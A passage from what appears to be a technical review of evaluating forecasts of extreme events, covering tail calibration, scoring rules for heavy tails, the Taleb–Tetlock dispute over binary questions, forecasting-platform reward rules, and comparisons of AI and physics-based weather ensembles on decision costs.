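Taillardat and colleagues argue that the extremists should rank closest to the ideal forecaster because they give each case the right kind of tail. A decision-maker might well disagree, because the last extremist states a probability of 7.7% when the true probability of exceeding some level is 1%, and 0.6% when it is 0.01%. Errors this large are a good reason for such forecasts to rank low under the CRPS.

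They look at the distribution of CRPS values in cases with very high outcomes, rather than the average. Their index measures how far this distribution departs from the one they expect for a climatological forecaster. In the simulation, it ranked the calibrated forecasters correctly, from the best informed to the least. But it rated some extremists above the ideal forecaster, so it is valid only for forecasts that have already passed a calibration check. They leave the theory behind the index to future work.

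### Which decisions a wrong tail affects

The theorem concerns levels that rise without limit. A proper score can still compare two forecasts at a fixed level, given enough data.

The theorem is even reassuring for some users, because the cost of acting on a forecast is itself a proper score. A forecast with the wrong tail index may therefore cost a user almost nothing. In the example, someone protecting against levels above 10 would act differently on the true and forecast probabilities only if C/L were between 0.01% and 0.0199%. If L is 100, the wrong forecast would cost this person at most 0.01 per case.

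A wrong tail matters more when losses have no upper limit. If damage equals the square of the level, the expected damage in the example is 2 under the true distribution but infinite under the forecast. The theorem does not cover a user with this loss, because it requires finite expected scores. A cap on the loss, such as the limit on an insurance policy, makes the expected damage finite under both distributions.

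Brehmer and Strokorb point out that the tail index is often only a tool for estimating something else, such as a very high quantile, and that scores handle these quantities better. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) note in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* that the same argument would count against using scores to judge a variance, since mixing a tiny share of a very spread-out distribution into a forecast can give it any variance while barely changing its score.

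They also trace part of the problem to the data. If outcomes followed the mixture with λ equal to one in a million, a sample of 10,000 would have a 99% chance of containing no outcome from H. Without such an outcome, no method could use the sample to distinguish the mixture from G.

### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail separately from the score. They check whether outcomes above a high level t are both as frequent and as severe as the forecasts imply.

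The first check divides the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. This occurrence ratio should be close to 1. The second uses only the outcomes that exceeded t. If F(y) is the forecast probability of an outcome of y or less, then for each such outcome

z = [F(y) − F(t)] ÷ [1 − F(t)]

For an observed outcome y above a threshold t, z is the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome no higher than y, given that the outcome would exceed t. If the forecasts describe severity correctly, the z values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the forecast tails are too light.

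A single ratio combines the two checks. For any u between 0 and 1,

R(u) = number of outcomes above t with z ≤ u ÷ sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t

Forecasts are tail calibrated if, in expectation, R(u) approaches u for every u as t rises towards the highest possible outcome. The diagnostic plot shows R(u) against u, with one curve for each t. If the forecasts are tail calibrated, the curves should approach the diagonal as t rises.

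Suppose the forecast probabilities of exceeding 15 mm of rain add up to 50, but 60 days exceed it, and only 15 of those have z below 0.5. Then R(1) is 1.2, so heavy rain was more common than forecast. R(0.5) is 0.3 instead of 0.5, so the rain on those days was also more severe than forecast.

The severity check uses only days when the outcome exceeded t. Selecting cases by outcome usually rewards exaggeration, but this check compares each outcome with what the forecast implied for days above t, so a forecaster who exaggerates how severe those days will be gets too many z values near 0. A forecaster who gets the severity right but states ten times the true probability of exceeding t passes the severity check and has an occurrence ratio of 0.1.

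Tail calibration, like ordinary calibration, does not require information about individual cases. The climatological forecaster in the simulation by Taillardat and colleagues has none and still passes the checks. Allen and colleagues therefore also apply the checks within groups of cases. When they sorted the simulated cases into three groups by the true mean, the ideal forecaster passed in every group and the climatological one failed.

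They tested the method on one-day forecasts of rain and snow at 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, with 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations. The original forecasts came from 51 runs of a weather model. Two statistical corrections turned the runs into smooth distributions, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which can have a heavier tail. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better than the GEV version, so an evaluator who looked only at the CRPS would have chosen it, even though its tails were clearly too light.

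Allen and colleagues judge the GEV version to be tail calibrated, but their formal tests, in which a low p-value is evidence against calibration, give less clear results.

| Level | GEV: p-value for occurrence | GEV: p-value for severity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

At 10 and 15 mm, all the other forecasts had p-values close to zero on both tests. The tests assume that the cases are independent, but heavy rain often falls at neighbouring stations on the same day, so the p-values overstate the evidence against every forecast.

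The highest level, 15 mm, is only about the 99.5th percentile, so around 400 observations exceeded it. The definition concerns the limit as the level increases, so applying it to these data means assuming that forecasts reliable at 15 mm would also be reliable at 100 mm. The method also does not rank miscalibrated forecasts.

### Scoring only the largest observations

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, return to scores but apply them to ratios, dividing each of the k largest observations by the (k+1)th largest. If the outcomes have a heavy tail and these observations are far enough out, the probability that a ratio exceeds x is approximately x^(−1/γ). They score each forecast as if its tail had exactly this Pareto shape, with the forecast's own γ.

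With the logarithmic score, the average for a forecast with tail index γ is

ln γ + (1 + 1/γ)m

where m is the average logarithm of the ratios. The score is lowest at γ = m, which is a standard estimate of the tail index called the Hill estimator. If the five largest observations are 40, 20, 15, 12 and 10, the ratios to the smallest of them are 4, 2, 1.5 and 1.2, and m is 0.67. A forecast with γ = 0.67 then scores 1.26, compared with 1.31 for γ = 0.5 and 1.33 for γ = 1.

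This gets around the theorem because even a mixture with 1% of H now counts as having H's tail. When G is true, the mixture's expected score is 0.06 and the true distribution's is −0.14, so the difference is no longer tiny.

The method requires a strong assumption about the data. If the true distribution were the mixture with λ equal to one in a million, H would make up most of the tail only above a level of 1,000, which outcomes exceed about twice in a trillion cases. In any realistic sample, the method would give a better score to an index of 0.25 than to the correct 0.5. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger also allow a version that scores each forecast's actual distribution above the chosen level. This version measures the fit at that level but does not directly target the tail index.

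Even in favourable conditions, the method needs a lot of data. In simulations with two kinds of heavy-tailed data, Fréchet and Burr, the true index was 1 and the method had to choose among 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. Each simulation was repeated 100 times. With 1,000 observations, the method did not reliably find the right index. With 100,000, it found it essentially every time for the Fréchet data, but for the Burr data only when k was a small fraction of the sample.

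They then applied it to 1,340 US claims for injuries in car accidents, with five candidate values of γ from 0.3 to 1.3. The best scores were tied between 0.8 and 1. If γ is 0.8, a claim above the chosen level has a 0.3% chance of being more than 100 times that level. If γ is 1, the chance is 1%. The expected claim is finite in the first case and infinite in the second, so an insurer can't tell from these data even whether the expected claim is finite. Among claims made without a lawyer, 0.5 scored best.

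The theory assumes that observations are independent and come from the same heavy-tailed distribution, which is not true of daily weather. In further simulations, the method still worked with large samples when the typical size of the outcomes varied by up to a factor of two, as long as the tail index stayed the same. Users also have to choose k. A large k includes ordinary observations that do not have the limiting shape, and a small one leaves too few.

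### Averaging over places with different extremes

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues deal with a different problem, which arises when an evaluator averages a score over many places. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, so the places with the most variable extremes dominate the average. But if roads and drains in each place suit the local climate, a 50% error in the forecasts' spread may be equally serious everywhere.

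A score is locally scale invariant if a small proportional error in a forecast's scale costs the same whether that scale is large or small. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues require this only for the part of the distribution above a high level, and call the property local tail-scale invariance. The censored logarithmic score has it, but the threshold-weighted CRPS does not. They therefore propose a scaled version of the weighted CRPS. With lower scores better, it is

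D(X, y)/D(X, X′) + ½ ln D(X, X′)

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, y is the outcome, and D is the average distance between two values after raising anything below the chosen level to that level. The first term measures the error relative to the forecast's own spread. The second term stops forecasters from improving their score by exaggerating the spread. If we double the outcomes, the forecasts and the level, every score rises by the same amount, so the differences between forecasters' scores stay the same.

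They demonstrated this with distributions fitted to the annual maximum water levels of the Great Lakes from 1918 to 2020. The scale was 0.395 for Lake Michigan-Huron and 0.175 for Lake Superior. Model A had the right scale for Michigan-Huron but a scale 50% too large for Superior, and model B had the reverse. A score that treats the lakes equally should rank each model first about half the time. In 1,000 simulated series of 100 years, the weighted CRPS strongly favoured A. The scaled version came close to an even split except at very high levels, where the distributions' different shapes affected the result.

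They also compared four models of the heaviest rainfall each year at 685 stations in the northeastern United States, each with at least 60 years of data. The Gumbel model fixes the tail index at 0, and the GEV model estimates it. The other two add a trend linked to temperature, in either the location of the distribution or the frequency of extreme rain. With signs reversed so that lower is better, the scores above each station's 90th and 99th percentiles were:

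| Model | Weighted CRPS, 90th | Weighted CRPS, 99th | Scaled version, 90th | Scaled version, 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.0865 | 0.010178 | 0.156 | 1.531 |
| GEV | 0.0860 | 0.010201 | 0.080 | −0.893 |
| Trend in location | 0.0857 | 0.010199 | 0.064 | −0.906 |
| Trend in frequency | 0.0854 | 0.010195 | 0.060 | −0.901 |

At the 90th percentile, the weighted CRPS and its scaled version both rank the model with a trend in frequency first. At the 99th, the weighted CRPS ranks the Gumbel model first by a tiny margin, but the scaled version ranks it last by a wide margin. A station with 60 to 115 years of data has only about one year above its 99th percentile. At very high levels, only the censored logarithmic score still showed statistically significant differences.

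The scaled score is proper, so the theorem of Brehmer and Strokorb applies to it too. The score gives equal weight to equal proportional errors, which suits a weather service that wants to serve every district equally well. An insurer whose losses are concentrated in the places with the heaviest rain would have reason to give those places more weight. The score is undefined for a forecast that gives no probability to outcomes above the chosen level, because D(X, X′) is then zero.

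## 2019 to 2023: the dispute over yes-or-no questions about rare disasters

Forecasting tournaments mostly ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a war will kill more than 1,000 people before the end of the year. The Brier score can rate the answers, but it is the same whether the war kills 1,001 people or a million. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, thinks this makes skill at such questions almost worthless for managing risk. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped run the best-known tournaments, disagrees.

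Taleb and Tetlock (2013) wrote in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* that most real exposures vary with the size of the event and that yes-or-no bets capture them poorly. They never finished the paper, and each side later cited it to support its own position.

### From a probability to an expected loss

*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) gives the example of a fund that earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of that day's price move. Its managers predict that the average move over a week will be below 1. If the moves are 1 on five days and 0 on two, the average is 0.71, so the prediction is right, and the fund gains 2. If the moves are 0 on six days and 5 on the seventh, the average is still 0.71 and the prediction is still right, but the fund loses 18.

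The general argument concerns losses above some threshold K. Let P(x) be the probability that the loss exceeds x. Then

expected loss from events above K = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, from K upwards

The first term alone would be enough if every such event had size K, and the integral adds the extra harm from larger events. For a standard normal distribution the integral is small, adding about 15% to the first term when P(K) is 1% and 6% when P(K) is one in 10,000.

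Now suppose the loss has a Pareto distribution, with P(x) = x^(−α) for x of 1 or more. Taleb calls α the tail index. It is the reciprocal of γ, so a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the integral equals K × P(K)/(α − 1), and

expected loss from events above K = K × P(K) × α/(α − 1)

With α = 1.15, the last factor is 7.67 for any K. Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the minimum size that counts as one therefore underestimates the expected loss by that factor.

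This factor alone does not make a probability forecast useless. A user who knew that α was 1.15 could multiply by 7.67, and a 10% error in P(K) would then cause only a 10% error in the expected loss. But α is uncertain too, and a yes-or-no score barely tests it. Suppose the true α is 1.15 and a forecaster believes it is 1.05:

| | True (α = 1.15) | Forecast (α = 1.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a loss above 100 | 0.50% | 0.79% |
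| Expected loss from events above 100 | 3.8 | 16.7 |

The forecast probability is wrong by 0.29 percentage points, which worsens the expected Brier score by less than 0.00001. The forecast of expected loss is more than four times too high.

The probability and the expected loss can move in opposite directions. Taleb shows this with a lognormal distribution whose mean stays fixed. When its spread, σ, rises from 0.5 to 2, the chance of exceeding the mean falls from 40% to 16%, but the contribution of outcomes above the mean to the mean itself rises from 60% to 84%.

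### Pandemics and the charge of a "masquerade"

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo applied the argument to COVID-19. Cirillo and Taleb had studied 72 historical pandemics and estimated that α was below 1 for the number of deaths. A distribution with such an α has an infinite mean, so the average death toll of past pandemics does not converge as more are included. (Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, but Taleb treats that limit as too distant to matter.) Taleb and his coauthors calculate that even when α is about 1.13 and the mean is finite, an average needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 from a normal distribution.

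They attribute the heavy tail to contagion, which multiplies small errors. If infections grow at a continuous rate of 12% a day instead of 10%, there will be 3.3 times as many after 60 days.

The share of events above a fixed threshold stabilizes much faster, because each event counts as only 0 or 1. Taleb and colleagues suggested that many forecasters prefer yes-or-no questions for this reason. They called the use of tournaments to assess tails the "superforecasting" masquerade, after Tetlock's name for the top 2% of forecasters. They recommended extreme value theory instead.

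They advised policymakers to act early against threats that can multiply, while action is cheap, and to treat uncertainty as a reason for more caution. They acknowledged that "there are frivolous risk claims" and limited the advice to systemic risks from fat-tailed processes that multiply.

### The reply of Tetlock, Lu and Mellers

In 2022, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments had not been designed to measure tail risks. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournaments and, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, supported five university teams from 2011 to 2015 to find the best ways to collect and combine forecasts. It aimed to improve analysts' probabilities for events whose outcomes would soon be known, so that forecasters could learn from the results.

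The organizers therefore chose events that the question writers considered 10% to 90% likely and avoided questions that were almost impossible or too easy, such as whether a nuclear war would kill 100 million people tomorrow. On more than 400 such questions, the superforecasting programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

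Tetlock and colleagues describe the two programmes as complementary. Theirs is meant to improve the combinations of hit rate and false-alarm rate that policymakers can choose from. In their illustration, superforecasters who catch 50% of events raise false alarms in 16% of the other cases, while ordinary forecasters with the same hit rate do so in 31%. Catching 99% of events raises the false-alarm rate to 90% for superforecasters and 96% for ordinary forecasters. Someone very worried about systemic risk could reasonably accept a 90% false-alarm rate.

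Tetlock and colleagues' main argument against Taleb is that choosing when to raise an alarm already requires a judgment of probability. If some risk claims are frivolous, somebody has to decide which ones, and a claim is usually frivolous because the disaster is too unlikely. Without that judgment, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Showing that a process is fat-tailed does not establish how improbable a disaster must be before society can ignore it. Preparation is also expensive, so governments have to rank threats. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

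They also concede that the benefit of their methods will probably fall towards zero as events become rarer, that neither side knows how quickly, and that nobody had tested whether their selection and training produce teams that can handle tail risks. They agree that the area under the ROC curve becomes unstable in fat-tailed settings, and that assessing a war with millions of deaths would require forecasts of the whole distribution and a different score, such as the logarithmic one.

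### Which claims conflict

Little dispute remains over the original technical point. Taleb is right that a good Brier score on yes-or-no questions does not establish skill at forecasting expected losses, and Tetlock and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

In the last reply, *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues go further. They deny that the programmes are complementary and write that being good at predicting P(K) "provides no information" on the expected loss. Their own formula shows that this is too strong, because K × P(K) is a lower limit on the expected loss and the integral is built from the probabilities of exceeding higher thresholds. A tournament could include questions with thresholds of 1,000 deaths, 10,000, 100,000 and so on. Each question would cover more of the total, but they could never cover all of it. With α = 1.15, events more than 1,000 times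 as large as K still contribute 35% of the expected loss above K.

They also present a new result about the reverse calculation, which finds the level that losses exceed with a given probability. A small error in the probability can lead to an infinite expected error in the level. Whether it does depends on how plausible it is that the true probability is almost zero. If uncertainty about a 1% probability follows a beta distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, the expected level is infinite when α is 1 or less. If the standard deviation is 0.3%, the expected level is finite for any α above about 0.1. The result matters to an engineer choosing the height of a dyke, but less to someone asking how likely water is to overtop an existing one.

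Taleb and colleagues then challenge Tetlock to show that revising the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. In the protect-or-not decision, this revision makes no difference to most users. It matters only to those whose threshold C/L lies between the two figures, and it saves them at most 2% of L. A revision from 1% to 10% changes the decision of every user with a threshold in between, including one with C = 2 and L = 100.

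The deepest disagreement is about whether people can decide on precautions without estimating probabilities. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this disagreement was partly why the 2013 collaboration collapsed. Tetlock's side has the better argument. If the possible loss is unlimited, C/L is zero, and under the rule every threat with any chance of happening warrants protection, which doesn't help in dividing a limited budget. Taleb and colleagues could answer that few threats belong to this class and that early measures against them are cheap, but deciding that a new virus deserves those measures still involves judging how likely it is to spread.

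Whether tournament skill carries over to rare events is an empirical question. Suppose the illustrative hit and false-alarm rates held for an event with a base rate of 1%. At a 50% hit rate, a superforecaster's alarm would mean a 3.1% chance of the event, and an ordinary forecaster's alarm would mean 1.6%. A user with a threshold of 2% should act only on the superforecaster's alarm, so even modest skill would be valuable if it carried over. Some evidence suggests that whether it does depends on the subject. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) reports that experts on nuclear proliferation had fewer false alarms than non-experts at every hit rate and over every forecast period. In at least two comparisons on changes to national borders, experts had fewer false alarms at some hit rates and non-experts had fewer at others.

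### How many questions a tournament would need

Suppose the true probability of each event is 1%. One forecaster says 1% and a rival says 0.1%. The first forecaster's advantage on each question is the rival's score minus their own:

| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage if the event happens | 0.0179 | 2.303 |
| Advantage if it does not | −0.000099 | −0.00905 |
| Average advantage | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
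| Standard deviation | 0.00179 | 0.230 |
| Questions needed | about 2,000 | about 1,100 |

The average advantage is 1% of the first row plus 99% of the second. Over n independent questions the total advantage grows in proportion to n, while its standard error grows with √n. The total reaches two standard errors when

n = (2 × standard deviation ÷ average advantage)²

which is 1,956 for the Brier score and 1,070 for the logarithmic score. These samples would contain only about 20 and 11 events.

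With 400 questions, roughly the size of the IARPA tournaments, the rival would still be ahead 24% of the time on the Brier score and 9% of the time on the logarithmic score. Karger and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for tiny probabilities, and here it nearly halves the number of questions needed. But if both probabilities were 100 times smaller, it would take about 100 times as many questions, roughly 200,000 with the Brier score and 110,000 with the logarithmic score.

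The number of questions needed also depends on the gap between the forecasts. Under the Brier score, it is 16q(1 − q)/d², where q is the true probability and d is the rival forecast's error. It takes about 180 questions to show that 10% is right and 1% is wrong, but about 5,600 to show that 17% is right and 15% is wrong.

These figures all assume independent events, but disasters often share a cause. One financial crisis can bring down banks in many countries, so in a tournament with a question about each bank, the twentieth failure would add little information to the first. Suppose the questions come in groups of 20, and one event in a group raises the chance of each of the others from 1% to about 11%. This correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance of the total by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, so the Brier score needs about 5,700 questions instead of 2,000. If all 20 events in a group always happened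 together, it would need about 39,000. Even that many questions would test only the probabilities of the disasters, not forecasts of their severity.

Karger and colleagues propose two substitutes that organizers can use. One is to ask questions about early warning signs that will be settled soon. The other is reciprocal scoring, in which teams of accurate forecasters predict each other's median forecast. Reciprocal scoring gives feedback within days, but it measures agreement, and skilled forecasters can share the same mistake. They may also fail to agree. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months without either group materially changing the other's views.

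### Reward rules on forecasting platforms

A tournament also needs to reward honest answers. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) found that several platforms, including Good Judgment Open, did not. These sites averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open and multiplied it by the share of that time in which the forecaster had taken part. Forecasts from the first few days therefore counted for more if the event happened early, because the question then closed and those days made up the whole period, than if nothing happened and the question stayed open much longer.

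Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the first two weeks, and the question otherwise stays open for a year and closes as "no". A forecaster who states p for two weeks and 0% afterwards expects a score of

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p²

A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% does best by choosing p = 74%. This is the same fault that comes from multiplying a score by a weight that depends on the outcome, with events here counting 26 times as much as non-events.

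The distortion is worst for sudden, unlikely events. If the event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, the report with the best expected score is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but their calculation uses a probability of 1 instead of 0.01.) They note that a question about nuclear war at the start of the Cuban missile crisis would have had this form. The remedy is to divide the total score by the question's planned length even when it closes early, as the platform Metaculus does.

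Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had reported the flaw to IARPA during the original tournaments, but other participants voted against correcting it. Sempere and Lawsen think Good Judgment's teams would have won anyway, because their lead was much larger than the 10% to 20% they might have gained from the flaw.

Even a proper score can discourage forecasters from working on rare events if they choose their own questions. Some platforms rank people by how much they beat the crowd on average. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows the event will not happen, saying 0% improves on the crowd's squared error by only 0.0025. Good forecasters typically beat the crowd by more than 0.05, so answering would lower their average. Yet changing the forecast from 5% to 0% would save a user with C = 2 and L = 100 the whole cost of protection.

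Prizes for the top few places create a different problem, because a forecaster may gain by betting on an unlikely outcome that nobody else has predicted. In simulated tournaments with five numerical questions and 30 other entrants, a forecaster who knew and reported the true distributions finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Widening or narrowing two forecasts raised this to as much as 17.3%. Sempere and Lawsen suggest using more questions, or a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets.

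Timing also matters when people need time to prepare. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, note that the plain average Brier score lets forecasters improve their scores by waiting for more information. They prefer a score that penalizes later errors more heavily, on the grounds that forecasting gets easier as a question nears its end. That may help identify talented forecasters, but a government that needs months to stockpile vaccines would want the early forecasts to count most.

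## 2023 onward: weather and time-series models compared on decisions

Researchers can check a global weather model at hundreds of thousands of places every day, while a forecasting tournament settles a few hundred questions. This makes weather a good field for studying what happens when the score used to shape a forecast does not match the decisions people make with it.

For decades, weather services forecast by solving equations for the motion of the atmosphere. From 2022, developers released models that instead learn from past weather, mostly as reconstructed in the global dataset ERA5. Early models included FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast beat HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather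 Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90% of 1,380 measures. But developers trained most of these early models to minimize squared or absolute error, which tends to smooth out extremes.

### The misplaced storm

Suppose a storm of size 10 hits one place and every other place has a value of 0. A forecast that puts the storm one place off is wrong by 10 in both places, so its summed squared error is 200. A forecast of no storm is wrong by 10 in only one place, so its error is 100. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. An emergency service would probably prefer the forecast with the misplaced storm, because it could use that forecast to put crews on standby in the region.

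Now suppose the forecaster knows that the storm will hit one of two places, with equal probability. Picking one of them gives an average squared error of 100, and so does forecasting no storm. Forecasting 5 in both places gives 50. With ten equally likely places, forecasting 1 in each gives the lowest average squared error. The further ahead a model forecasts, the more places are possible and the lower the predicted peak, so someone who acts only on a forecast above 8 never gets a warning.

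The model predicts the mean because it was trained to minimize squared error. A single run of a physics-based model instead shows one possible state of the weather, so its storms keep their full size even when they are in the wrong place.

### Single forecasts of record weather

Messori and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that tested physics-based and AI models on weather beyond the range of the training data. Zhang's team counted 162,751 cases of record heat over land in 2020. The physics-based model HRES beat the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on heat, cold and wind records at nearly all lead times. But the team measured errors only when a record occurred, which favours models that forecast extremes too often.

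Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared different ways of scoring the same 2022 forecasts, made up to ten days ahead by HRES and three learned models. HRES generally had the lowest squared error when they scored only the observed records. On a threshold-weighted squared error that covered all cases, HRES did considerably worse than the learned models at longer lead times, and a newer model, Aurora, was generally best. After they recalibrated all the forecasts, no model was consistently best.

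Their miss and false-alarm rates show why. For every 100 heat records that occurred, the models produced:

| Model | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

With C = 2 and L = 100, a user who protects whenever the model forecasts a record saves about 5,000 per 100 records by following HRES and about 2,600 by following Aurora. HRES is the best of the four for users with C/L below about 23%, and Aurora is best from there to about 71%. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecast* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division in some southern European cities, where HRES suited users with cheap protection and ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, suited users with expensive protection.

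The threshold-weighted squared error is a poor guide for the first group. When the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the threshold on opposite sides, it penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss. But the user with C = 2 and L = 100 loses 49 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm.

Users can also correct part of the problem. Someone who knows that Aurora's forecasts are too mild can act when it forecasts a temperature slightly below the record. Biegert and colleagues split the scores into discrimination and miscalibration, and found that miscalibration accounted for most of the difference in scores. The models had roughly similar discrimination, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind.

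### From single forecasts to ensembles

An ensemble avoids flattening the storm by showing several possibilities. In the example with two equally likely places, half of the runs can put a storm of size 10 in one place and half in the other. The summed CRPS is then 5, compared with 10 for a forecast of 5 in both places. Guessing one place or forecasting no storm also scores 10 on average. Training an ensemble on the CRPS therefore rewards keeping storms at full size.

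Diffusion models reach a similar result by learning to turn random noise into realistic weather maps, and different noise produces a different map. *GenCast* (2023) describes an early diffusion ensemble, and its developers also measured the ensemble's relative value across a range of cost ratios. According to Messori and colleagues, GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

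An ensemble is also useful to users with a wider range of C/L. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), one-day forecasts of unusually warm weather had positive value for C/L from 0.06 to 0.56 with a single forecast, and from 0.01 to 0.71 with an ensemble. A user with a C/L of 0.02 would benefit only from the ensemble.

Recent learned ensembles have also overturned the earlier result for record heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two learned ones over land in 2022. These were WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, and WeatherNext 2, which was trained on the CRPS. Three days ahead, the learned ensembles' Brier scores for record heat were 21% and 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records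 were hotter than every run of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

The learned ensembles still did better than the physics-based ensemble against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the record temperatures were hotter than all of their runs, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. A user who took the share of runs as the probability would have put the chance of reaching those temperatures at 0%.

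Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, moved the threshold beyond the old records. In forecasts two days ahead, four learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble on threshold-weighted CRPS at the old heat record. At two local standard deviations beyond it, they scored 55% to 62% better, though only 28 cases were that extreme. The results for wind were mixed, and a small version of GenCast did 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble at the old record.

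About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the old heat record came from cases where no record occurred. It assigned lower probabilities to records that did not occur, while its scores barely changed when records did occur. This helps a user whose protection is expensive more than one with C = 2 and L = 100. Van Velthoven and colleagues say their results do not establish the forecasts' value for any particular decision.

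The choice of reference data affects all these comparisons. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the weather at the time. Only 317,268 cases appeared in both. When they used ERA5 as the truth, the learned ensembles no longer had a consistent advantage. However, an ERA5-trained version of GenCast beat the physics-based ensemble in a separate test on 2020 data.

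Forecasting a local record is also a weaker test of extrapolation than it seems. GraphCast and AIFS forecast the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the highest amount in the region's training data. Messori and colleagues cite research that attributes this success to similar storms from other regions in the training data. By contrast, a version of FourCastNet trained without strong tropical cyclones forecast the strongest ones poorly.

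### Decision calibration

None of these scores shows whether a user can trust a forecast to predict their own costs. A forecast is decision calibrated for a user if the cost they expect after trusting it matches the cost they then bear. To check this, one goes through three steps:

- For each case, work out the expected cost of every action as if the forecast were true, and choose the cheapest action.
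- Average these expected costs over all cases.
- Compare the result with the average cost that the chosen actions actually led to. The difference is the cost gap.

Forecaster B, from the example with 1,000 cases, gave a probability of 0.5 in 40 cases and 0 in the rest. A user with C = 2 and L = 100 who trusted B would have expected to pay 80, all for protection. The actual cost was 280, a gap of 200, because two events happened without protection. After recalibration, the user takes the same actions but expects to pay 280, so the gap disappears.

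A forecast can have a small gap between expected and actual loss without being useful. For example, a user who follows the base rate of 1% expects to lose 1,000 and does lose 1,000. Judging a forecast therefore requires looking at the actual loss as well as the gap.

### Frost, heat and wind power

Raeth and Ludwig applied this idea to forecasts for 2021, up to 15 days ahead. They compared 50 runs from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with 50 from ArchesWeatherGen, a learned ensemble that uses diffusion.

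In the frost task, a farmer decides whether to protect a crop. An unprotected crop is lost if the temperature falls to a threshold θ or below, and is safe at θ + 3 °C or above. In between, the damage changes in a straight line. Raeth and Ludwig varied θ from −4 to 4 °C. Losing the whole crop costs 10r, and protecting a crop that was never in danger costs 10(1 − r), where r is between 0 and 1. If the farmer expects to lose a share s of the crop, protection is cheaper when

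(1 − r)(1 − s) < rs, that is, when s > 1 − r

With r = 0.6, the farmer should protect when the expected damage is above 40% of the crop.

The heat task has the same form, with θ from 30 to 38 °C, and represents a city deciding whether to protect vulnerable people. In the wind task, a power company promises to deliver between 10% and 100% of its maximum output, or switches its turbines off. Promising more earns more, but the company pays a penalty for any shortfall.

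The two ensembles had similar overall scores for temperature, and ArchesWeatherGen had a slightly worse CRPS 7 and 10 days ahead. The decision results varied much more. The table gives ArchesWeatherGen's results relative to the physics-based ensemble:

| Task | Lead time | Cost gap | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, low θ | 15 days | up to 19% smaller | up to 15% lower |
| Frost, high θ | 15 days | up to 15% larger | up to 11% higher |
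| Heat, high θ | 10 days | up to 18% smaller | up to 9% lower |
| Wind power, highest penalty | 1 day | smaller | slightly lower |

Growers of hardy plants should therefore choose ArchesWeatherGen, while growers of plants that suffer in mild cold should choose the physics-based ensemble. For heat, ArchesWeatherGen did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe. At a θ of 36 °C, the two ensembles had identical costs at many places in central Europe because neither ever led to protection.

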